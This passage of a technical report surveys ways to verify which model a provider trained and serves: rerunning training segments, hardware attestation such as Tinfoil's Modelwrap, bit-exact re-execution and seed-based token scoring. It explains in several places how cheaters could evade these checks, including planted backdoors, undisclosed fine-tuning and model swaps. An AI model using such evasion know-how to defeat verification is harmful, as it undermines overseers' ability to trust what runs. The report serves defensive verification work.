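As with sampled blocks of weights, random checks of segments can easily miss a small change. A verifier who checks 29 of a run's 1,000 segments has only a 2.9% chance of choosing any particular one. To have a 95% chance of finding a backdoor planted in a single segment, the verifier would have to repeat 950 segments.

The tolerance can also hide cheating. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a cheater did only 35 of the 50 training steps in a segment, and the segment passed when the verifier checked it. It passed because the verifier's tolerance was unusually loose, to allow for the large variation in GPU calculations for that type of network. Deterministic kernels like DeepSeek's would allow a much stricter comparison. Nguyen and colleagues did not test cheaters who design their records to pass.

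The most serious gap is that the verifier doesn't check that the segments form a single run, so a developer could submit genuine segments from one run and the final weights from another. To close this gap, the verifier has to check that each segment ends with the weights that the next one starts with, and that the last one ends with the evaluated checkpoint. This check needs only the hashes, so the verifier can do it for the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the check but have not built it.

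Liu and Sharma (2026) link every update this way in *Training Witnesses*. As the model trains, their software records a hash of each batch of data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. It immediately repeats about 1% of the updates and signs the record. If a developer used undeclared data in 300 updates, the software would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them. A verifier can later check the record on a single processor core, and can ask whether the developer used a particular piece of data.

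Liu and Sharma tested their method on language models with up to two billion weights. In its best setting, on two GPUs, training took up to 19% longer. They consider zero-knowledge proofs of training too slow to be practical, but their faster method depends on a hidden program that runs on the developer's own machine. They assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the whole computer. The verifier also needs the final weights, so the method doesn't cover models that outsiders can reach only through an API.

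To check a promise that certain test questions were left out of training, a verifier would have to search all the training data for them as well as rerun segments of the training. The developer would first commit to the full dataset, in order. Searching it takes far less computing power than training. Rerunning random segments would test whether the weights came from that dataset. If the weights or data are secret, this work has to happen on the developer's premises or on equipment that both sides trust.

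Checking a promise that there was no undisclosed fine-tuning depends mostly on the links between segments, especially the last one. If the final hash in the record differs from the hash of the evaluated checkpoint, someone changed the weights after the recorded run ended. If all the links are intact, any secret fine-tuning must have happened within the recorded segments, where a random sample could still miss a short burst of it.

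## Showing that the recorded weights are the ones loaded on the server

Suppose an evaluator has published the hash of the checkpoint it tested, and a provider says its servers run the same one. A customer can't confirm this just by asking a server to hash its weights, because the provider controls the server and could program it to return the published hash whatever weights it had loaded. The customer needs a report that the provider can't forge, even though it comes from the provider's own machine. Some recent processors can produce such a report about the software they run, and with some extra work it can cover the weights too.

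### Trusted execution environments

Whoever operates a computer can normally read and change everything in its memory. In a cloud data centre, this includes the cloud company, because its software divides each physical machine into the virtual machines that customers rent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the computer that the operator can't see into. Cohere offers AI models on such hardware, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* for customers explains that the processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that never leave the chip, and can detect tampering. AMD and Intel both make server processors that protect a whole virtual machine this way.

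Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPU as well as the processor. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a mode for this, in which the two encrypt the data they send each other.

Cloud companies mostly sell TEEs as a way to keep customers' data private. For checking a model, remote attestation is the more useful feature. The hardware signs a report of the software that the machine started with.

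### What the hardware signs

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The processor hashes code as it loads into the TEE. It puts these hashes, called measurements, in a report and signs the report with a key tied to the chip. The client (the customer's software) checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker, then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software should produce.

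The company Tinfoil hosts AI models in TEEs. According to its *Attestation Architecture*, the processor first measures the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and then the kernel, the core of the operating system. The measurements also cover the kernel's command line, a short list of settings it receives at startup. The virtual machine then checks a separate attestation from each GPU and does not start if one fails. The client doesn't have to repeat this check, because the processor's measurements cover the code that performs it.

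A genuine chip can run in an unsafe configuration, so a genuine signature is not enough. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* tells customers to check that the report shows debugging is disabled, because debugging would let the operator look inside. It also sets a minimum firmware version for AMD machines.

The provider might send an old report, made before it changed the software. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two defences. With AMD processors, the client sends a new random number each time, and the signed report must contain it. With Intel processors, an Intel service checks the report and issues a token that expires within minutes.

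An operator could also cheat by producing reports on a machine that runs the recorded weights and answering customers' questions on a different one. To prevent this, the TEE creates a pair of encryption keys when it starts. It keeps the private key in its protected memory and puts the public key in the signed report. The client encrypts its questions with the public key, so an ordinary server can't read them. At Cohere, the machines that serve one customer can share private keys only after checking each other's attestation.

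### How Modelwrap covers the weights

Even when all this works, the client may learn nothing about the weights, because the processor measures what the machine starts with, and the server normally reads the weights from disk afterwards.

In a post from February 2026, which it updated in June, Tinfoil (2026) describes a solution called Modelwrap. The processor can't measure weights that haven't loaded yet, but it can measure their expected hash and the code that will check them against it. The procedure has five steps:

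1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout.
3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image, which gives a 32-byte root hash.
4. Tinfoil writes the root hash into a public configuration file and puts that file's hash in the kernel's command line, which the processor measures.
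5. When the serving software asks for the weights, the kernel hashes each block as it comes off the disk and checks it against the root. If a block fails, the software gets an error instead of the data.

The last step uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that Android phones have used to protect their system files since 2013. The kernel checks the data before returning it, so the serving software needs no changes.

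Suppose a provider has promised the public model Kimi K2 but wants to save money with a quantized copy.

| What the provider tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Puts the quantized weights on the disk | The kernel rejects any block that differs |
| Also changes the root hash in the configuration file | The file no longer matches the hash in the command line, so the startup check fails |
| Also changes the command line | The measurements change, and the client refuses to connect |
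| Removes the check from the kernel | The measurements change, and the client refuses to connect |
| Redirects customers to an ordinary server | The server lacks the private key |
| Publishes the quantized version as a new release | The client may accept it, but the change is on the public record |

Tinfoil needed 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package Kimi K2, which takes up 554 GB. A provider has to do this only once for each version. Loading the weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer when the kernel checks every block, so a model that normally loads in two minutes would take a little over three and a half. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed because the kernel has nothing more to check.

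Neither the startup measurements nor the disk check would detect the change if an intruder broke into the running server through a bug and altered the weights in GPU memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, which would make it practical to check them repeatedly while the model is in use.

Tinfoil considered simpler methods. A provider could build the weights into the virtual machine's startup image, but it would then need a separate image for every model. It could also check a signature on the files before loading them, but the operator controls the disk and could swap the files between the check and the loading.

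In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), software inside the TEE instead hashes the weights once at startup and puts the hash in its signed statements. This could be more convenient for a verifier, because the software could compute the same tensor hash that the evaluator recorded, whereas Modelwrap's root hash is harder to compare with that record.

### Matching the root hash to an evaluation

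The root hash depends on how Modelwrap packed the files as well as on the weights. According to Tinfoil's technical documentation, *modelwrap* (2026), the tool fixes the versions of the packing programs so that everyone gets the same image. It also mixes in a value computed from the model's name and version, so identical weights under a different name have a different root hash. To let users make this comparison, an evaluator should therefore run Modelwrap on the files it tested and publish the root hash with the name and version it used.

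If the weights are public, anyone can make the comparison without the evaluator's help. They download the version the evaluator tested, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the one in the attested configuration. This is the closest a hosted model comes to source verification on Ethereum, because a stranger can recompute the expected value instead of taking it from the provider.

If the weights are secret, outsiders can't recompute the root. If they see the same root in March and in June, they know that the provider is still using the same weights, but not which weights those are. Imamura makes this point about secret software in general, where the client learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". Someone who has had access to the weights must therefore vouch for the root. If METR had been able to vouch for the root of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI served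 the model this way, users could tell whether they were getting the version that METR tested.

Because Modelwrap's root doesn't include a secret random value, someone could probably package a public model under a company's name and compare the roots to see whether the company's "proprietary" model is a renamed copy. This poses little risk to a company that trained its own weights, because nobody can guess them.

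An auditing program inside a TEE could provide that assurance instead, as *Attestable Audits* proposes. Imamura has a similar design for secret software. The prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script, but the design also allows for model weights. A developer could still run many audits and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance which tests they require.

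Attestation can also keep the weights secret. A developer can encrypt the disk image and release the key only to a machine that has proved which software it runs. Tinfoil offers this to customers who don't want Tinfoil to see their weights.

### Why outsiders need to read the attested software

The kernel's check guarantees that the disk image contains the right weights, but the serving software doesn't have to use them. It could load all 554 GB and then answer with a smaller model hidden elsewhere in the virtual machine, or send the questions to another company. The hardware would measure this software like any other, and if the provider had published the measurements as approved, the client would accept them.

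*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) writes the usual test for accepting a server's software B as

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

where m(B) is the software's measurement and L is a public log of approved releases. The client accepts B if the attestation is valid and the measurement is in the log. Neither condition concerns what the software does. The paper's own example is a promise not to train on users' images. For a model check, the promise would be that the server answers every question with the recorded weights, and someone has to read the source code to find out whether it does.

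To check that this source code produces the measurement, the reader has to rebuild the software, much as a contract verifier does, so the build must be reproducible. Tinfoil publishes the source of all its security-critical components and describes its virtual machine image as reproducible byte for byte. GitHub's servers build each Tinfoil release and record the expected measurements in Sigstore's public log. Cohere also describes its software as open and reproducible, and publishes its reference values as signed releases.

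Apple relies much more on researchers examining finished programs. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, which is meant mainly to keep users' data private. Apple publishes the measurements of all the code in a log that it can't edit without detection, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple also promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already out, so outsiders may have to wait weeks to examine a release that is already in use.

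Apple publishes only part of the source code for Private Cloud Compute, and outsiders can't reproduce its builds. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this mattered. Each request includes a token showing that the device may use the service, and in the published code, the server checks the token's signature. The researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, and the server still answered. An attacker would also have needed a second, valid token, and the flaw didn't involve the model. But anyone who had read the published code would have been wrong about what the server did. A reproducible build would at least have let researchers find out whether the running program differed from the source or Apple had switched the check off in a setting.

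The three systems differ in how much an outsider can check:

| | Tinfoil | Cohere | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the report | The customer's software | The customer's software, or Intel's service | The user's device |
| Where the reference values are | Public log | Signed public releases | Public log |
| Can outsiders rebuild the software? | Yes | Yes, except for some platform firmware | No |
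| What covers the weights | A separate root hash | The measurements, according to Cohere | The same protection as the code |

Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. But Cohere's field-by-field guide to the report has no separate entry for the weights, so a customer with an evaluator's hash would have to ask the company which measurement to compare it with. Apple protects its model files against tampering, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that the models are not openly accessible. An outsider therefore can't connect the protected files with an evaluation.

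Cohere's service, which is still in beta, sends an attestation certificate with every answer. Customers can keep the certificates as a record of which environment produced each answer, and this record could help in a later dispute. Cohere's app shows a green shield next to each protected model, but Cohere warns customers not to treat the shield as proof, because nothing ties what the app displays to the customer's own connection.

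Even Tinfoil's customers need to check more than the machine their software verifies. That machine is a router, which runs in its own TEE and checks the servers that hold the models. The router's code determines which public repository defines each model, but the router accepts the latest release. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would start using it and the router's own measurements would stay the same, much as a proxy contract keeps its hash when its owner upgrades the implementation.

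A customer who wants a particular checkpoint should therefore get the router's list of current releases, find the root hash in the relevant release and compare it with the evaluator's. Each answer also includes the name of the server that produced it, so the customer can look up which release that server was running.

### Trusting the chip makers

A client can tell a genuine report from a forgery only because the chip maker vouches for the key that signed it. If a chip maker helped a provider cheat, or a thief stole the right keys, a false report could pass every check described so far. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the processor, the GPU, their firmware and Intel's checking service among the things customers have to trust. Some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can confirm that it is a genuine, known version but can't read its source code.

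This is probably a reasonable risk for most commercial customers, because Intel or AMD would have much to lose and little to gain by helping an AI company pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. A government might not be willing to rely on a rival country's chips, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a form of verification that doesn't require it to.

Apple has tried to depend less on any one company. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, with Google's Titan security chip. For parts that an attacker could use to steal users' data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent companies. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the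 host machines.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* objects that requiring two companies' hardware to agree means users have to trust more vendors, with more firmware and longer supply chains. The requirement does make a report harder to forge, but it doesn't help if one company's component has a bug that the other's can't detect. It probably protects better against a dishonest chip maker than against ordinary mistakes.

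Hardware support is also uneven. elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support this kind of protection, and that Anthropic used TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's. A provider that uses several kinds of chips might be able to attest only some of its servers. Customers would then need software that connects only to attested servers, because the provider could truthfully advertise attestation and still send their questions to a server without it.

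### Who has the machine

People with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat these protections, and some of the known attacks are cheap. This matters more for checking a model than for keeping data private. A cloud company has little reason to attack a protected server it rents to a hospital, but a provider suspected of swapping models would profit from the swap and may also own the building that houses the server. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent company has custody of the machines.

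When the provider keeps its own machines, outsiders can inspect how it handles them. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it and switching on a tamper detector. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) covers its controls over this preparation for the year to July 2025, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined those controls for the report. For the servers in Google's data centres, Apple keeps a permanent record of every piece of hardware.

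Apple also hides who sent each request, so an attacker who has taken over a few servers can't steer a chosen person's data to them. This defence would be less useful for checking a model, because a provider that wanted to cut costs with a cheaper model wouldn't need to target particular customers. It could tamper with a tenth of its servers and save money on whichever requests reached them, and a customer whose requests went to the other servers would notice nothing wrong.

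## Re-running requests to check which model answered

A provider that tampers with its servers may still be able to show a valid attestation, but a verifier can also test the answers those servers return. The verifier runs a recorded request through the evaluated checkpoint on equipment it trusts and compares the result with the recorded answer. This is re-execution, which Ethereum's nodes do with every transaction. Unlike those nodes, two AI servers that correctly run the same model often produce different results from the same request, so the verifier has to distinguish harmless differences from those caused by a changed model.

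### What the verifier runs

The verifier first hashes its own copy of the weights and compares the hash with the evaluator's record. It also needs the server's settings and the complete input, including any instructions the provider added. Inputs can differ without anyone noticing. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that ran past midnight and used two different inputs, because the chat template of Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date. In some tests, this alone changed the results for up to 37.6% of the prompts.

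The recorded answer should come from the customer or from someone watching the network. If the provider supplied the records, it could answer customers with one model and log answers from another.

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for more likely tokens. A server set to greedy decoding (a "temperature" of zero) always picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures it picks at random, and less likely tokens get a better chance as the temperature rises.

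The verifier should feed the provider's answer to the trusted copy and check, at each position, which token that copy would have chosen next, so that one early difference counts only once. Letting the trusted copy write its own answer and comparing the two texts would be a mistake, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again with several in progress at once. The two texts often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had almost nothing in common. Checking the provider's answer also takes less computing time, because the model can process a finished text in a single pass, typically at three to five times the speed of writing it.

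### Why the same weights give different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Decoding was greedy, so tokens were not chosen at random, but the model still produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

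The cause was the batch size, the number of requests the server was handling together, which changes with demand. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains only one such sum, the GPU splits it between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, each unit takes whole sums and adds the numbers one after another, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly, and occasionally the difference changes which token has the highest logit.

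According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations in ordinary language-model inference rarely depend on the order in which GPU units finish, though many engineers blame that order for inconsistent outputs. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same bits. The results look random to a user only because they also depend on other requests, which the user can't see. This helps the verifier, since a server can record its batch sizes or keep them from affecting the result.

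Changing the type of GPU also changes the rounding. Cooper and colleagues gave three small models the same test questions on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of the questions produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, even with greedy decoding. At about 1% of positions, the two highest logits were within 0.1 of each other, and changing the GPU typically shifted the gap between them by 0.06. Higher precision made the shifts much smaller and token changes much rarer, but no level of precision ruled out token changes unless the arithmetic was identical.

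### Making every answer repeatable

If a provider uses batch-invariant kernels, the number of other requests being processed no longer affects the output. All 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical once Thinking Machines Lab switched to these kernels. A verifier with the same type of GPU and the same software can then require an exact match. The kernels also give the same result whether the model is generating an answer or processing a finished one, so the verifier can still use the faster single pass.

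The drawback is speed, because the GPU has to use one method for every batch size even where another would be faster. Published estimates of the slowdown seem to conflict, mainly because some give the extra time and others the lost throughput (work done per second). The table converts them all to lost throughput.

| Source | What it measured | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Matrix multiplication alone | About 20% |
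| Gond and colleagues | Matrix multiplication alone, for one layer of a small Llama model | 63% |
| LMSYS | Whole runs of 256 requests to Qwen3-8B, on average | 26% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | A whole run of 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B | 38% |
| Gond and colleagues | A server writing 11 answers at once | 56% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Servers running much larger models | Up to 74% |

The two matrix multiplication figures come from the same set of kernels, tested on different matrices and probably different machines. The 38% figure corresponds to a run that took 42 seconds instead of 26, which LMSYS reports as a 61.5% slowdown. The 20% figure is the least useful for estimating how much capacity a provider would lose, because it leaves out everything else the server does. Better kernels, such as the ones DeepSeek wrote for V4, can reduce the loss. A provider that relies on general-purpose kernels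 should expect to lose at least a quarter of its capacity.

Two newer systems avoid most of that loss. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each new prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates text. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with their method.

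Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then replay the latest ones in batches of a fixed size. If the replay gives a different token, the server goes back to that point and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The server replays tokens only when a user requests a repeatable answer. This limits the extra computation but weakens an audit, because the provider would know in advance which answers someone might check. The provider could serve the evaluated model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

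Neither system gives the same bits on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues come closer with kernels that avoid the GPU's specialised matrix units, which round differently from one generation to the next. The linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, gave identical results on all three GPU types. The attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones, still used ordinary kernels and caused the only remaining disagreement in their tests, one token on one maths problem.

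### Reproducing an ordinary server bit for bit

A provider may not need special kernels at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, left two popular inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, unmodified and recorded the conditions under which they ran. A second run under the same conditions gave results identical to the last bit. The record has five parts:

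| What to record | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Different designs add and round differently |
| Exact weights, in the number format served | Quantized weights are different numbers |
| How the provider divides the model among GPUs | Each GPU may compute only part of a sum |
| Software versions and custom kernels | They determine the order of additions |
| Batch size at every step | It can change which kernel the software chooses |

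The first four rarely change while a server is running. The batch size can change with every token, but recording it takes only one number per step. If the server mixes prompts still being processed with answers being generated, the provider also has to record each request's stage and length. The verifier doesn't need the other users' text, because the words in neighbouring requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests.

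The verifier doesn't always need the same type of GPU as the server. An H100 and an H200 gave identical results, as did two versions of the A100, but an A100 and an A40 did not. But the verifier has to repeat the calculation the way the server did it. If the server generated the answer token by token in changing batches, processing the finished text in one pass may produce different rounding, so an exact check of an ordinary server can lose the speed advantage of a single pass.

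Some kernels' results can't be reproduced this way because the kernels add partial results in whatever order the GPU finishes them. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for models whose weights are stored as small integers. One quantized version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results with vLLM's usual kernel and varying results with an alternative. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model in the tests whose results did not repeat, for the same reason. A provider that wanted to allow such checks could usually choose a different kernel or quantization format.

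Comparing only the text would waste most of this precision, because two different models often choose the same next token. Cankaya suggests that the provider save a hash of the model's internal values at the last layer, near the end of a long answer. Those values depend on nearly everything the model has computed up to then. A secretly fine-tuned model might give the same answer to an ordinary question, but its internal values, and therefore the hash, would almost certainly differ.

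The five-part record is probably the most promising approach for a provider willing to cooperate, because it adds so little overhead. But Cankaya tested it on rented GPUs, and recording every batch correctly may be harder on a busy commercial service.

### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

A verifier might not own the provider's type of GPU, or might not want to trust it. Badash and colleagues showed that an ordinary processor can exactly reproduce single GPU matrix multiplications, and Cankaya later extended the idea to a whole language model, Qwen3-4B.

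The emulator has to copy every rounding step, including ones that NVIDIA doesn't document. An A100's matrix unit, for instance, aligns eight products at a time with the largest one and cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window before adding the products. GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials. Cankaya ran one of these approximations on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4 GB table. A separate catalogue lists which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each size of matrix.

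The emulator exactly reproduced one of the model's two main kinds of block on four types of GPU, and about 71 million intermediate values in the other kind. It also reproduced a complete pass through the model. The main exception was the H100 with very short inputs. In one operation on a 100-token input, 37.9% of the values differed because NVIDIA's library had switched to a kernel that the emulator doesn't cover.

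The emulator works only for NVIDIA GPUs and for models that use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, although Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks. Speed should be manageable if the verifier checks only a sample. If the verifier re-ran 3,200 requests a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the arithmetic alone would keep about three large server processors busy. Cankaya expects emulation to need at least ten times as many.

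### Scoring a token with a shared seed

Often the provider hasn't recorded its batch sizes, or the verifier has different hardware and no emulator. The verifier then has to allow for small differences and decide when differences are too large or too frequent. Greedy decoding makes this fairly easy, but most services pick tokens partly at random, so even a perfect copy of the model could pick a different token.

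Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of that uncertainty by having both sides use the same random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its probability under the model. The seed determines all the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same noise to its own logits and find the token that should have been chosen.

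Their score, Token-DiFR, is the verifier's highest total minus the verifier's total for the token that the provider returned. If both sides choose the same token, the score is zero. If they disagree only because of rounding, and rounding changes no logit by more than ε, the score can't exceed 2ε. This is because the provider's token had the highest total on the provider's machine, and the gap between that token and any other can differ by at most 2ε on the verifier's machine. A different model can change the logits by much more.

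The following example uses invented logits for the next word after "The weather today is", with a temperature of 1.

| | sunny | warm | cloudy | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the shared seed | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.90 | |
| Verifier's logits | 5.00 | 4.60 | 3.00 | |
| Verifier's totals | 4.70 | 4.72 | 3.90 | warm |
| Honest provider's logits, on another GPU | 5.02 | 4.59 | 3.00 | |
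| Honest provider's totals | 4.72 | 4.71 | 3.90 | sunny |
| Quantized model's logits | 4.70 | 4.10 | 3.60 | |
| Quantized model's totals | 4.40 | 4.22 | 4.50 | cloudy |

The verifier expected "warm". The honest provider returned "sunny", which scores 4.72 − 4.70 = 0.02. The quantized model returned "cloudy", which scores 4.72 − 3.90 = 0.82. Both tokens differ from the expected one, but the second score is 41 times as large. The verifier caps very large scores so that a single outlier can't decide the result. It then averages the scores over many tokens and compares that average with those from runs known to be honest.

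Counting matching tokens would be a much weaker test. Karvonen and colleagues report that honest runs agree on over 98% of tokens, although their detailed results include two honest set-ups of one model that agreed on 95% and 97%. Models with weights quantized to 4 bits still agreed on 92% or 93%. Even runs with the wrong seed agreed on 76% to 85%, because many positions have only one likely token.

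The shared seed also blocks an easy way to cheat. Without a seed, a verifier can measure the average probability that the trusted model assigns to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues passed this test with a quantized model by slightly lowering its temperature, which brought the average back to normal. Token-DiFR still detected the change because the tokens no longer matched the noise generated from the seed.

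### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues measure their tests by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a test scores a sample of tokens from a dishonest provider higher than a sample from an honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that false accusations are rare, so they also report a stricter version that considers only thresholds at which the test wrongly flags at most 1% of honest samples. The table gives both for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The table also includes a subtler change than 4-bit weights: the server saves memory by storing its intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) in 8 bits.

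| Evidence | Change to detect | Tokens in the sample | AUC | Stricter AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tokens | 8-bit cache | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| Tokens | 8-bit cache | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activations | 4-bit weights | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Activations | 8-bit cache | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

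A few hundred tokens are therefore enough to detect 4-bit weights, but a verifier who plans to accuse someone should collect a thousand or more.

The last two rows use a second method, Activation-DiFR, which compares activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. A model may have thousands of these for each token, so the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, which condenses them into a much shorter list, perhaps eight numbers. The provider sends its list with the answer, and the verifier computes its own and measures the distance between the two. This works with so few tokens because activations differ even when both models choose the same word. The provider can send lists for only some of the tokens, which can reduce the extra data to under half a byte per token.

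Activation-DiFR doesn't show that the claimed model generated the answer. A provider could generate the text with another model, run it through the claimed model and send the resulting activations, which would be correct. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would save nothing, since it would still have to run the claimed model. This is a good reply if the provider wants to cut costs, but a weaker one if it has another reason to swap models, because running a finished text through a model takes much less computation than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

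Their experiments covered quantization, wrong settings and software bugs, but not secret fine-tuning. A light fine-tune might change ordinary answers less than 4-bit quantization does, and a backdoor might not change them at all until someone used the trigger. The published results therefore give little evidence of how well a statistical test would catch these changes, and an exact comparison of internal values would be safer.

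### What mixed hardware does to the test

The verifier sets its threshold from honest runs. If those runs come from several types of GPU or several serving programs, their scores vary more, which can hide small changes. Karvonen and colleagues found that mixing made almost no difference for two models with about eight billion weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, a verifier using mixed hardware could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even in samples of 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, it could detect the change with a few thousand tokens.

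The same model produced a worse result with Hugging Face's software. The weights were correct and unquantized, but the average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of their main set of honest examples because the differences seemed too large to call harmless. That choice is reasonable, but it makes their best-known figures depend on which software they counted as honest. A provider and verifier should agree on the permitted hardware and software before the test, or they may argue about it afterwards.

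Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Anyone can download this model's weights, so the researchers needed no help from the companies. They used greedy decoding, which needs no seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's score was close to that of the original 16-bit model. SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score shows a difference from the reference set-up, but that difference may not be in the weights.

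This kind of spot check is useful today for models with public weights. But it would miss a provider that used the right model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the provider to accept a seed with each request and to say how it turns the seed into noise.

### Proofs for a verifier who can't have the weights

The methods so far require the verifier, or someone it trusts, to have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then proves, for example, that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given request. The verifier can check the proof without learning the weights or repeating the computation.

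A verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims to have multiplied two very large tables of numbers. The verifier chooses random numbers, uses them to combine the entries of the claimed result, and compares this with a combination computed from the original tables, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying them. If any entry of the result is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, with cryptography that keeps the tables hidden.

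These systems normally work with whole numbers, so someone first has to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. A weight of 0.37215 might become 372 thousandths. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), point out that the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. They consider this acceptable for inference. But the difference creates the same problem as quantization for anyone matching a service to an evaluation, so the evaluator should test the converted model or check the conversion.

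The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. These are early results, as Karvonen and colleagues and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report them:

| System | What it proved | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | An answer | GPT-2, 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through a model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | One token of an answer | 7 billion weights | About 44 minutes |
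| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 4 minutes |

Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming a separate proof for every token. A single pass over the finished answer gives the logits at every position, so one larger proof could probably cover the whole text in much less time. Proving every answer this way would still be far too slow, but it might be fast enough for an occasional audit.

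In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still described zkLLM as the fastest system, at 15 minutes per pass. They compared only four systems, and researchers may well have built faster ones since. Ethereum's block proofs are much faster because smart contracts already compute with whole numbers and do far less arithmetic than a large model.

### Proofs of test results and of training

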